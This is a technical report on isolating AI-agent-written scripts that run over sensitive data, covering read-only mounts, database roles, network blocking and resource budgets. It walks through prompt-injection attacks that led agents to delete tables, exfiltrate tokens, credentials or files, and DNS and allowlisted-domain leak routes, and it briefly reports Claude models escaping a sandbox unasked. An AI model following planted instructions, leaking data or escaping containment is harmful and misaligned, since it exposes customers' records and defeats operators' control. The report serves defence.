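# Running AI-written scripts on sensitive read-only data: budgets, output limits and isolation by process sandbox, WebAssembly or enclave

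## Why agents run scripts over data, and what must be protected

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. One common tool runs programs, and developers increasingly use it to answer questions about datasets far too large for a model to read. The agent writes a short program for one question, a machine that holds the data runs it without human review, and the agent reads only what the program prints. This report calls such a program a *script*.

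Having an agent run scripts over data saves money and often gives better answers than having a model read the raw tables. It also gives unreviewed code access to records that their owner may be legally required to protect.

As an example, an invented company holds 2,000,000 customer-support records in 40 GB of Parquet files, a format for large tables that stores each column's values together. Each record contains a 16-character account number and the text of the customer's complaint. To answer an analyst's questions, an agent may run up to 200 scripts per session, each limited to 90 seconds and 4,000 characters of output. The agent's language model runs on another company's machines.

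### The script loop

Suppose the analyst asks which product fault most often makes customers write in a second time.

1. The agent receives the question with a short description of the files.
2. It writes a script, usually in Python, and hands it over for running.
3. The *runner*, a trusted program on the machine with the data, starts the script inside a *sandbox*: an isolation boundary together with a policy on what the script may touch.
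4. The script reads the files, computes and prints. If it is still going after 90 seconds, the runner stops it.
5. The runner passes at most 4,000 characters of the result back to the agent. This limit is the *output cap*.
6. The agent either answers the analyst or writes another script.

An agent's first script in a session often prints the column names and a few sample rows, because the agent does not yet know what the table looks like. Later scripts count and compare. When a script crashes, the agent gets the error message instead of a result and writes a corrected version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a commercial version of this loop called the *Code execution tool*. It returns the script's normal output, its error messages and a number that marks success or failure. Each container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access, and in one mode the tool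 stops any Python step after 90 seconds.

### What happens when a script opens a file

Two lines of Python are enough to show which parts of a computer the data owner relies on:

```python
f = open("/data/support/march.parquet", "rb")
print(f.read(4))
```

On an ordinary Parquet file, this prints PAR1, the characters that start every such file. While the script runs, it is a *process*, a running program with its own memory that other processes cannot normally read. A process cannot read a disk directly. It has to send a request to the *kernel*, the privileged core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and the network. This request is called a *system call*. The script makes system calls to open the file, read from it and write the output, and Python makes many more while it starts up. The kernel checks each call against the process's permissions and either carries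 it out or returns an error.

Suppose the owner claims that no script can change `march.parquet`. The claim holds only if the kernel refuses every request to write to the file, the processor prevents the script from accessing the kernel's memory, and the runner starts the script with the right permissions. All the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold is called its *trusted computing base*. Python is not part of it, since even a hostile interpreter would have to go through the kernel to change the file.

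The trusted computing base, meaning the components that must work correctly for a claim to hold, depends on the claim. For the claim that a printed count is correct, it includes Python and the script. An ordinary kernel cannot support the claim that the firm running the machine is unable to read the records, because that firm controls the kernel.

### Why the data stays out of the model's context

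A language model reads text as tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each, and its context window limits how many it can read at once. At roughly four characters per token, 40 GB of plain text comes to ten billion tokens, far more than a window of a million tokens can hold. The support records would come to even more, since Parquet files are usually compressed. Models also tend to get worse as their input grows, well before the window is full, which researchers call context rot.

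In the older way of connecting agents to data, the agent called each tool directly, and every result passed through the model on its way to the next tool. In November 2025 Anthropic described how this adds tokens for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. For example, an agent that copies the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from a file store into a customer database has to read the transcript and then write it out again, which can add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic proposed that the agent instead write code that calls the tools.

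Two widely repeated figures from that proposal measure different things. The drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 came from having the agent open only the tool descriptions it needed instead of loading all of them at the start. The other figure concerns data, where code in the sandbox filtered a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows so that the model saw only five. Both figures are illustrations of the method, not benchmark results.

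Anthropic's measured savings are smaller. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of checking which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. A script adds up more than 2,000 expense lines and returns the two or three names, so the model receives 1 KB instead of 200 KB. Across a set of complex research tasks, though, average use fell from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or 37 percent. A later Anthropic document, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports a similar saving of about 38 percent in billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. It also reports that where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8 percent. These are all Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they fit the expectation that scripts help when there is a lot of data to discard.

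*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the same idea to the prompt itself, independently of any vendor's tool. The method puts the long input into a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to reach parts of it. The model writes code, the session runs it, and only a short extract of the printed text goes into the model's history. If each round adds *c* tokens and the context window holds *K*, the model gets at most *K*/*c* rounds, however large the input. The code can also call a language model on any slice of the text, which makes the method recursive.

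GPT-5 scored zero on questions over 1,000 documents because it could not take in all 6 to 11 million tokens. The recursive version answered 91.3 percent correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 a question. Most of that gain came from moving the text out of the context, since a version that could run code but not call a model on slices still reached 88.0 percent. Code alone did worse than direct reading on OOLONG, a benchmark where the answer depends on the meaning of nearly every line, because it had to fall back on matching keywords. GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read everything directly, 36.0 with code alone and 56.0 with code plus model calls. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports the same division in a small open model trained on short tasks and tested on long ones. Its scripts carried over well where a program could solve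 the task, but the model struggled where many passages needed judgement.

For the support company, this affects confidentiality as well as accuracy. A script can count tickets per product without any text leaving the machine. To count the customers who sound ready to cancel, it would need a model to read the tickets, and the model belongs to another company. Each call would send ticket text to that company, and the 4,000-character cap would not cover that text unless the runner counted it too. The calls can also multiply. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction with two open models, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and steep growth in tokens.

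### The parties

| Party | In the example | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The support company | Holds the records and answers for them |
| Machine operator | The cloud firm that runs the server, if the company rents one | Controls the hardware and the software beneath the sandbox |
| Model provider | The company that hosts the model | Receives every question, script and returned result |
| Agent | The model in its loop | Writes the scripts and reads the results |
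| Outsider | Any customer who files a complaint | Chooses words that then sit in the records |

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on data-analysis agents by two adversaries, an outside contributor who can only supply data and a dishonest or compromised employee who can only type questions. Neither has direct access to the model, the software or the database system. The outsider is easy to overlook because he never logs in, but most of the attacks don't require the two to cooperate. The outsider can plant text in the data he supplies, and the attack takes effect when an honest analyst asks an ordinary question.

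One company may have several of these roles. If the support company uploaded its files to Anthropic's hosted code execution tool, Anthropic would provide the model, run the scripts and hold the records, and its zero-data-retention option would not apply. If the support company runs the scripts where it keeps its files, the model provider receives only what goes into the conversation.

The protection worth using depends on whom the data owner distrusts. Process sandboxes (ordinary processes that the kernel restricts) and WebAssembly (a program format with no built-in access to files or network) protect the machine from the script. Enclaves (hardware-protected execution environments) protect the records from the machine's operator. With any of these, the model provider still receives whatever a permitted script prints.

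### Four harms, and what read-only access does about them

The usual first precaution is to give scripts read-only access so that they can't alter the data. A script with write access can damage records by accident, for instance by saving a cleaned-up table over the original, or because an outsider has manipulated the agent. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows between agents and databases, describes a merchant who hides an instruction to delete the users table in his description of a matcha tea. An agent asked to summarise products reads the description and deletes the table. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in data or messages as if it were an instruction from its user. With read-only access, the database rejects the deletion even if the model follows the merchant's instruction.

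Read-only access does not prevent leaks, because a script needs only permission to read data to leak it. File permissions allow a script to print a column of account numbers, which then go to the model provider as an ordinary result. Supabase, which makes a database platform, added a read-only mode to its MCP software for agents, but its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) still identifies prompt injection as the main concern even with that mode on.

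File permissions also don't protect the host, the machine on which the scripts run. A script that tries to load all 40 GB into memory can freeze the machine without changing any data. Wang and colleagues describe a request to compare every customer with every similar customer, which an agent turns into a join of a 30-million-row table with itself. The intermediate results grow almost with the square of the number of rows and exhaust the memory without breaking any access rule. A hostile script might also exploit a flaw in the kernel to take over the machine. The read-only setting would then no longer protect the data, because the kernel enforces it.

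Wrong results are probably the most common harm, and the one security people discuss least. A script that counts complaints when the analyst wanted customers will run without errors and print a believable number. In an example from Wang and colleagues, dividing 37 defects by 1,000 gives 0.037 in Python but 0 in a database that divides whole numbers. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) describes a test in which a business analytics agent said an orders table had no location column, although the documentation listed one. These errors happened without an attack, but an outsider can also cause wrong results deliberately, for example by planting a note that all revenue figures need multiplying by 1.5. Read-only access stops a faulty script from corrupting the next script's input, but neither it nor any isolation layer can make the faulty script's own answer right.

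### Why a well-behaved model is not enough

Most of these protections would probably still be necessary with a more careful model, because even careful models write bugs. Some bugs do no damage. Zhang and colleagues found many syntax errors in scripts written by Qwen3-Coder, an open model, but a syntax error only stops the script. A wrong filter or a runaway loop raises no such error. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it also finds more ways around obstacles. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox, without being asked to, in order to finish a task.

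Prompt injection is harder to deal with than bugs. It resembles SQL injection, an attack in which a stranger's text ends up as part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the stranger's text separately, but a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the model "inherently confusable" and compares it to a privileged deputy whom a less privileged person talks into misusing that access. The NCSC therefore advises reducing the risk and the damage instead of waiting for a cure, and abandoning the use if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

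Processing data with scripts gives planted instructions fewer chances to reach the model. Python code that counts rows doesn't act on instructions in their text, and the model doesn't see that text until a script prints it. But agents often print sample rows, and an error message may quote the value that caused it. A customer can also make his text more likely to appear in a sample by filing the same complaint a hundred times.

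The security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a setup similar to the support company's. In Willison's (2025) account, a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets, and one ticket contains instructions to copy a table of secret access tokens into the ticket itself, where the attacker can read them. The agent's database account bypassed the rules on who may see which rows. Supabase, whose software the demonstration used, replied that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to spot dangerous text. It acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

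That attack relied on the agent being able to write to the ticket, which gave the attacker a way to get the data. Read-only access would have closed that route. In the support company's system, a planted instruction might still make the agent print account numbers, which would expose them to the analyst and the model provider but not to the customer who planted it. They would reach him only if the script or the agent had some connection to the outside. An agent that reads support records already handles private data and untrusted text. If it can also communicate externally, it has the dangerous combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

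Training has made models much harder to fool. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, succeed about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. The second figure matters more to an owner whose customers can write in as often as they like. Wang and colleagues tested six data-analysis systems, including commercial products from Databricks and Google, with 350 prepared attacks and 3,075 trials in all. The main finding is that every system was vulnerable through at least five of the eight weaknesses they examined. They chose the attacks to cover distinct methods, so the success rates do not predict how often real attacks would work.

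Human approval of each step is a weak safeguard. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93 percent of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. An analyst who had to approve 200 scripts in a session would probably do no better.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and the agent sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. It did so in 24 of 25 tries with the same prompt. Because the prompt came through the user, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. For that reason, and because only one prompt was tested, the figure doesn't measure how often prompt injection through data succeeds. Anthropic concluded that only the agent's environment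 could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of its reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

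## Making the data read-only and closing the ways out

Before the first script runs, the support company can make a smaller copy of the records, let scripts read that copy but not change it, and then close the routes by which data could leave.

### Cutting the data down

Scripts cannot leak data that is not on the machine. To find the faults that make customers write in twice, a script needs the product, the date, the complaint and some sign that two complaints came from the same person, but not the account number. A trusted job can replace each account number with a random code and keep the list matching codes to numbers where no script runs. Hashing the number, or passing it through a fixed scrambling function, protects less because anyone who knows a customer's number can hash it the same way and look for the match.

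The command below makes such a copy for complaints from 2026. It is written for DuckDB, a database engine that reads Parquet files directly.

```sql
COPY (
  SELECT c.code AS customer, t.product, t.opened_on, t.complaint
  FROM 'raw/*.parquet' t JOIN codes c USING (account_number)
  WHERE t.opened_on >= DATE '2026-01-01'
) TO 'snapshots/2026-10-07/tickets.parquet' (FORMAT parquet);
```

The complaint column is harder to clean, because customers type their names, account numbers and illnesses into it. A search for 16-character strings will find most of the account numbers but not the illnesses. If analysts mostly ask about products and dates, the company can have the trusted job replace the text with a column for the type of fault.

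The copy also has to stay the same for the whole session. Two hundred scripts of 90 seconds each can take five hours, and customers keep writing in during that time. If one script counts all complaints and a later one counts them by product, the totals won't match, and the agent may waste scripts investigating a difference caused only by new mail. The job should write each snapshot to a new directory and never edit it afterwards. Each snapshot also needs a deletion date, because it keeps the records of customers who later ask the company to erase them.

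A live database can do something similar. PostgreSQL, a widely used database server, groups statements into transactions, and a new transaction can see the same snapshot as an existing one (PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*). The existing transaction must still be open when the new one starts, but keeping it open for five hours hinders the server's cleanup of old rows, so a copy is usually simpler.

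### Mounting the files

On Linux, *mounting* makes a disk or directory appear at a chosen place in the directory tree. A *bind mount* makes an existing directory appear at a second place, where it can be read-only while the original stays writable.

```sh
mount --bind /srv/snapshots/2026-10-07 /sandbox/data
mount -o remount,bind,ro,nosuid,nodev,noexec /sandbox/data
```

The second command is needed because the traditional system call for creating a bind mount ignores the read-only option. Recent versions of the mount program can make both calls from one command. This protects the files only if the script has no other path to them and no privilege to mount the directory again with different options. Namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the machine, can remove the other paths.

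Submounts are easy to get wrong. Suppose the company keeps customers' attachments on a separate disk, mounted inside the snapshot directory. A plain bind mount leaves that disk out, so the script finds an empty folder. A recursive bind mount includes the disk, but the second command above makes only the top directory read-only, so the script can still change the attachments. Linux 5.12 added a system call that can make the whole tree read-only. On older kernels, the runner has to remount each submount read-only separately.

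The remaining options matter if a harmful file ends up in the snapshot. With nosuid, the kernel ignores the mark on a program file that makes it run with its owner's privileges, often the administrator's. With nodev, the kernel doesn't treat special files on the mount as devices, so a script can't use one to read the raw disk and bypass file permissions. With noexec, the kernel won't start programs stored there. Python can still read a text file on the mount and run the code in it, so noexec does little against scripts.

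A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel and no access to the host's directories. The host can attach the snapshot as a virtual disk and mark it read-only in the *hypervisor*, the software that runs the virtual machine. A script that takes over the guest's kernel still can't write to the disk, because the hypervisor runs outside the guest and rejects the write. The file system on the disk image must be clean beforehand, because a guest that mounts one left over from a crash tries to write repairs. The image also must not change while a guest is using it, because the guest's kernel caches blocks it has already read and would mix old data with new.

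Scripts also need somewhere to save charts and intermediate tables. An empty in-memory directory works well if it has a size limit and the runner deletes it after each script. A sort too large for memory needs a size-limited directory on disk instead. Some libraries have to write next to the data, for example to build an index. For these, an *overlay* stacks a writable layer on top of the read-only directory, and the two appear to the script as one ordinary directory. When a script first opens an existing file for writing, the kernel normally copies the whole file into the writable layer, so changing one byte of a 2 GB file uses 2 GB of scratch space.

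### Links and path checks

The runner sometimes opens files on a script's behalf, for instance to collect a chart from the scratch directory. The script could have left a symbolic link there, a small file that points to another path. If `chart.png` points to the runner's password file, a runner that checks only the name will fetch the passwords, because it is allowed to read them even though the script is not. Anthropic describes this problem in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The software has to follow links to their real target before it checks the path.

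```python
real = os.path.realpath(requested)
if os.path.commonpath([real, "/sandbox/scratch"]) != "/sandbox/scratch":
    raise PermissionError(requested)
```

The check compares whole directory names because a prefix test would also accept `/sandbox/scratch-old`. A running script could still swap the file for a link after the check but before the runner opens it. Linux's `openat2` system call prevents this by resolving and opening the path in one step, and it can reject any path that leads outside a given directory. The runner can also avoid the problem by waiting to check the file until the script and every process it started have ended.

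Cowork avoids many path checks by running the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only Cowork's settings folder and the folders the user selects. It offers read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete modes, and a company's administrators can restrict which folders employees mount. The support company would use read-only for the snapshot and read-write for scratch space. The no-delete mode suits a person's working folder, although an agent that can't delete a report could presumably still overwrite it.

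### Read-only access to a database

If the records are in PostgreSQL instead of files, the company can restrict access in several ways, and each fails differently.

| Method | What PostgreSQL rejects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Role, meaning a database account, with only SELECT rights | Changes to tables that the role may only read | The role has a forgotten privilege, or can call a function that runs with its owner's rights |
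| Read-only transaction | Changes to ordinary tables, and all CREATE, ALTER and DROP commands | Submitted SQL ends the transaction |
| Connection that is read-only by default | The same changes, in every new transaction | Submitted SQL turns the default off |
| Connection to a standby server, a live copy of the main one | Any change to the database | The standby takes over as the main server |

Read-only transactions offer less protection than their name suggests. The PostgreSQL manual describes them as a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent every write to disk. According to the manual, the read-only setting is always on in a standby server, and no session can change it. But if the main server fails and the standby replaces it, existing sessions stay connected and the database becomes writable. The script's database role therefore still has to lack write privileges.

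A suitable role needs only a few lines:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE support TO agent_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reporting TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON reporting.tickets TO agent_reader;
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

`reporting.tickets` can be a view, a stored query that leaves out the account number. By default, PostgreSQL reads the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner, so the agent's role needs no access to the table itself. The last line mainly catches mistakes, because a session can turn the default off.

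The role must not inherit wider powers. Some PostgreSQL privileges let a role read files on the server's disk. The trade publication Forkast, reporting on a bypass in Postgres MCP Pro, advises withholding those privileges. The database vendor pgEdge warns that functions that can escape the transaction must also be restricted. It tells customers to treat its read-only mode as "protection against accident rather than against an adversary".

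### Why the rule belongs in the server

Many developers enforce the read-only rule in a wrapper, a program between the agent and the database that inspects or packages each query. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, for example, ran the agent's query in a read-only transaction and then rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that this failed because the server accepted several statements in one string. The submitted text could end the transaction and then run other statements with the database account's full rights, including one that deletes every table.

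A researcher reported the flaw eight days after the software's release in November 2024, and a Datadog engineer found it independently the following spring. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but never updated the published package. In August, people were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week.

Datadog advises using a restricted role in any case, but that alone doesn't isolate users from each other. The wrapper reused its database connections, so one caller could set a one-millisecond time limit and make other people's queries fail. Datadog's patch allows only one statement per call and discards the connection afterwards.

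Amazon Web Services (AWS) used a different kind of wrapper. Its PostgreSQL software for agents checked submitted SQL against an incomplete list of forbidden patterns. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) says the strongest control is a role with minimal privileges, "so that the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed another bypass in the same component, which could be used to run operating-system commands on customer-managed database servers.

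A text filter works only if its author has predicted what the database will do with every possible query, and an attacker can get past it with one function the author forgot. The database server checks permissions after it has worked out which tables a statement uses, so rewording the statement doesn't help an attacker. It is hard to say how common faulty wrappers are. Akamai, a network and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and reported vulnerabilities in the servers of three widely used projects. That is a small share, but the tool may have missed some.

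### SQLite and DuckDB

SQLite and DuckDB run as libraries inside the program that uses them, with no separate server. A script that loads the library itself can choose its own settings or open the files directly, so only the mount restricts it. The settings below help when the runner executes the SQL and the agent supplies only the query text.

SQLite can open a database file read-only with `mode=ro`. The `immutable=1` setting also skips all locking and change detection, according to SQLite's *Uniform Resource Identifiers*. If the file changes anyway, SQLite may return wrong results, so this setting is safe only on a frozen snapshot. The `query_only` setting is weaker because submitted SQL can switch it off, according to Datasette (2021), a project for publishing SQLite databases.

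None of these settings is enough to keep SQL away from other files. The ATTACH command opens other databases in the same connection and, according to SQLite's *Database Connection Configuration Options*, can create and write them by default. Even if the program turns off writing to them, ATTACH can still open them for reading. SQLite's *Defense Against The Dark Arts* recommends lowering the limit on attached databases from ten to zero when SQL comes from an untrusted source. It also suggests a callback that approves or rejects each operation. The program should also turn off extension loading, because an extension can add functions that read any file.

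SQLite's documentation suggests that preventing unauthorised file access depends on blocking ATTACH as well as making the connection read-only. Willison (2026) therefore overstates the protection in one summary in *Can DuckDB run untrusted SQL as safely as Datasette runs SQLite?*, which says that read-only SQLite connections inherently prevent such access.

He is right that DuckDB needs more than its `read_only` option. DuckDB can read any text file as a table, including the system's list of user accounts, and `read_only` doesn't prevent that. Three settings do most of the work:

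```sql
SET allowed_directories = ['/sandbox/data'];
SET enable_external_access = false;
SET lock_configuration = true;
```

These settings limit DuckDB to one directory and stop later queries from changing the configuration. The directory list doesn't restrict what DuckDB can do inside that directory, so the mount should still be read-only. According to an advisory reproduced by Corgea, a security company, a product called Arc had relied on a text filter to screen DuckDB queries. After a researcher reported a bypass in May 2026, the developers fixed it with the first two of these settings.

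DuckDB's settings have not always blocked access to files. JuliaLang's *`sniff_csv` provides filesystem access even when `enable_external_access` is disabled in duckdb* records a test in which a function that guesses a file's format still read system data. The DuckDB project says that its settings do not replace a sandbox and that people should treat SQL like Bash or Python code.

### Closing the exits

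Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that restrictions on files and on the network depend on each other. A script with network access can send out whatever it reads, even if the data is read-only, and a script that can change system files may be able to give itself network access. The support company's scripts should have no network access by default. If a script needs exchange rates, the trusted job can download them and add them to the snapshot.

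Blocking network access must include blocking name lookup, the service that turns a name such as example.com into a numeric address. A script can leak data without connecting to the attacker directly by putting the data in a made-up name under a domain the attacker owns, then looking up that name. The company's own lookup server forwards the request to the attacker's server. A name can have about 250 characters, enough for more than a dozen account numbers.

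A script without network access can still exchange messages with other programs on the same machine through a Unix socket, which is an entry in the file system. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because sending a message doesn't change a file. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program that starts containers, amounts to access to the host. The runner should expose only the sockets a script needs.

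Credentials should stay outside too, since any script that can read a password can print it. Programs often keep passwords in environment variables, so the runner should start scripts with none set. It should also block the internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary credentials. DuckDB has its own store of secrets, which any query can use. If those secrets allow writing to a cloud storage folder, a query can write there.

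Sometimes a script must use an outside service that requires a login. For this, Anthropic's web version of Claude Code uses a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved traffic. The agent has only a limited credential that the proxy recognises. The proxy checks each request, including which branch of a code project it would change, before adding the real access token.

Many proxies check much less. The one built into Claude Code's local sandbox checks the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that a script may be able to give an approved name but connect to a different site, and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives the script a way to send data out. A custom proxy can decrypt and inspect the traffic, but the owner has to build and maintain it.

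Claude Code's other defaults suit a programmer's laptop better than a server that stores complaints. Scripts can read almost every file on the machine, and if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. Both defaults can be changed. A runner for sensitive data should refuse to start a script when any part of its sandbox is missing.

### Data that left through an approved domain

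An outside party showed Anthropic how an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, can fail even when the software applies it correctly. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its list. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

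Anthropic now describes each entry on the list of allowed domains as permission to use every function a script can reach at that address. It previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Many common services accept uploads from any customer, so allowing a cloud storage provider's domain also allows uploads to an attacker's account there.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. It put the proxy there because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Because of that location, an attacker who took over the virtual machine's kernel could presumably bypass the proxy. The support company could likewise approve only specific operations in a specific account and reject all other requests to the same address.

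Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products held up, but the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed. A data owner who builds a proxy should expect to spend much of the security review on it.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks many of these measures. The company's red team wrote it for coding agents on developers' machines, so some items must be adapted for a system that runs scripts on sensitive data.

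| Control | NVIDIA's rank | For the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access to arbitrary sites | Mandatory | No network |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Writes to scratch space only |
| Block writes to configuration files anywhere | Mandatory | Runner settings and Python's startup files out of reach |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Only the snapshot, scratch space and Python's own files visible |
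| Sandbox the whole development tool and everything it starts | Recommended | The same limits for every process a script starts |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | A virtual machine, if the owner doesn't trust a shared kernel |
| Ask the user about every exception | Recommended | No exceptions, since nobody reviews the scripts |
| Supply secrets only where needed | Recommended | Credentials in the runner or proxy |
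| Clear out old sandboxes | Recommended | Scratch space deleted after each script |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules, for much the same reason that a database rule belongs in the server. A tool that checks an agent's commands can't monitor what happens inside another program that a command starts, but the operating system's limits also cover that program.

A data owner should mainly change the ranking of reads. A coding agent may have good reasons to look around a developer's machine, but a script counting complaints has none, so blocking its reads outside the snapshot should be mandatory. Configuration files deserve their high rank even here, because Python automatically runs certain files when it starts. A script that can alter one of them can insert its own code into every later script in the session.

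## Setting budgets for time, processor and memory

A script that can't change the records or contact anyone can still run forever, fill the memory or start so many processes that the machine stops responding. A *budget* is a limit on a resource that a script uses. The support company already limits each script to 90 seconds and each session to 200 scripts, but it also needs limits on processor use, memory, processes and disk space. Depending on the limit, Linux slows the script down, gives it an error that it can handle, or kills it without warning.

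### Wall-clock time and CPU time

*Wall-clock time* is the time that passes on a clock, whether or not the script is computing. *CPU time* is the processor time a script actually uses, added up over all its threads, the parts of a program that can run simultaneously. This script takes a minute of wall-clock time and almost no CPU time:

```python
import time
time.sleep(60)
```

The next one computes checksums in four threads:

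```python
import hashlib
from concurrent.futures import ThreadPoolExecutor

block = bytes(100_000_000)

def work(n):
    for i in range(200):
        hashlib.sha256(block).digest()

with ThreadPoolExecutor(4) as pool:
    list(pool.map(work, range(4)))
```

A script with four threads that each need 20 seconds of computing uses about 80 seconds of CPU time. It finishes in about 20 seconds on four free processor cores and about 80 seconds on one.

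The company needs to limit both CPU time and wall-clock time. A script that sleeps forever while holding 4 GB of memory would never reach a CPU limit, and four threads could use 360 seconds of CPU time within a 90-second wall-clock limit, slowing down everybody else's scripts.

### Limits on one process

The older Linux mechanism limits each process. The runner sets these limits just before it starts the script, and an unprivileged script can lower its hard limits but not raise them.

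`RLIMIT_CPU` limits the CPU time a process can use. According to the Linux man-pages' *getrlimit* (2025), the kernel sends the process a signal when it reaches the soft limit. The signal normally ends the process, but a script can catch it and keep running. The kernel repeats the signal every second and kills the process at the hard limit. A soft limit of 60 seconds and a hard limit of 65 would give a script a few seconds to print its partial results. Linux doesn't report an error if setting this limit fails, so the runner should read the value back.

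A script can exceed this CPU time limit by starting child processes. Each child inherits the limit but starts its own count at zero, so a script and its ten children can together use 11 minutes of CPU time under a 60-second limit.

`RLIMIT_AS` limits *address space*, the range of memory addresses that a process has reserved. A request that would exceed the limit fails, and Python usually raises a `MemoryError` that the script can handle. But a process can reserve far more addresses than it uses. Some data libraries *memory-map* a file, which reserves addresses for the whole file while the kernel loads only the parts the program accesses. A script that maps a 10 GB file to read 50 MB of it would fail under a 4 GB limit.

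The limit can therefore be too strict for a legitimate script and too loose for one that starts many child processes. Wendler (2026), in slides on reliable benchmarking, shows a program under a 1 GiB limit whose subprocesses may each use another 1 GiB. He also warns that the common `time` command can miss the CPU time of subprocesses.

Two other limits have misleading names. `RLIMIT_RSS` has no effect on current kernels, though it appears to limit physical memory use. `RLIMIT_NPROC` limits processes and threads per user account, not per script. If all scripts run under one account, a script that starts too many processes can prevent the others from starting any.

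### Limits on everything a script starts

A *control group*, or cgroup, is a set of processes that the kernel measures and limits together. Any process that a script starts joins the script's group automatically. The runner can create a group for each script by making a directory and writing the limits into files there:

```sh
mkdir /sys/fs/cgroup/runner/script-17
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/runner/script-17
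echo "100000 100000" > cpu.max     # one core
echo 4G > memory.max
echo 0  > memory.swap.max
echo 1  > memory.oom.group
echo 64 > pids.max
```

An administrator must enable the processor, memory and process controls for the parent group. The runner should put the process in its group before Python starts, because memory still counts toward the group the process was in when it first used that memory. The script must not have write access to the group's control files.

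`cpu.max` limits how fast a script can use the processor. The first number is the processor time allowed per period and the second is the length of the period, both in microseconds, so "50000 100000" allows half a core. With the same period and an allowance of one core, four busy threads use up their 100 milliseconds of processor time in the first 25 milliseconds of each period and then wait for the remaining 75. The script gets no error but runs more slowly. `cpu.max` doesn't limit total processor time. To cap that, the runner has to read the group's CPU time regularly and kill the script when it reaches the limit.

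`memory.max` limits the memory of the whole group. When the group reaches the limit, the kernel tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached file contents. If that isn't enough, the kernel kills a process. Python can't catch this, so it prints no error message and may lose output it hadn't yet written.

By default, the kernel may kill only one process in the group, which can produce wrong answers. If a carelessly written script divides the files among four worker processes and the kernel kills one, the script may add up the other three results and print the total. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 makes the kernel kill the whole group. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* also describes `memory.high`, a softer limit that slows processes down but never triggers a kill. It suits systems where another program monitors the group and responds. Without such a program, a script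 over the soft limit may barely progress before its 90 seconds run out.

Swap, the disk space that the kernel uses as overflow memory, has a separate limit that is off by default. A script with a 4 GB memory limit could therefore push many more gigabytes to disk and slow the whole machine, so the example sets the swap limit to zero. Files in an in-memory scratch directory count towards the memory limit, so a script that saves a 1 GB table there has only 3 GB left. Cached contents of the Parquet files also count, but the kernel can drop them, so reading 40 GB doesn't by itself exceed a 4 GB limit.

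`pids.max` protects against a *fork bomb*, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. The copies can use up the kernel's process numbers before they fill the memory. At the limit, starting another process fails with an error, but existing processes continue. Threads also count towards the limit, and many data libraries start one per core, so a harmless script on a 96-core server could exceed a limit of 64. The runner should also set the number of threads those libraries use.

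### The timer outside the script

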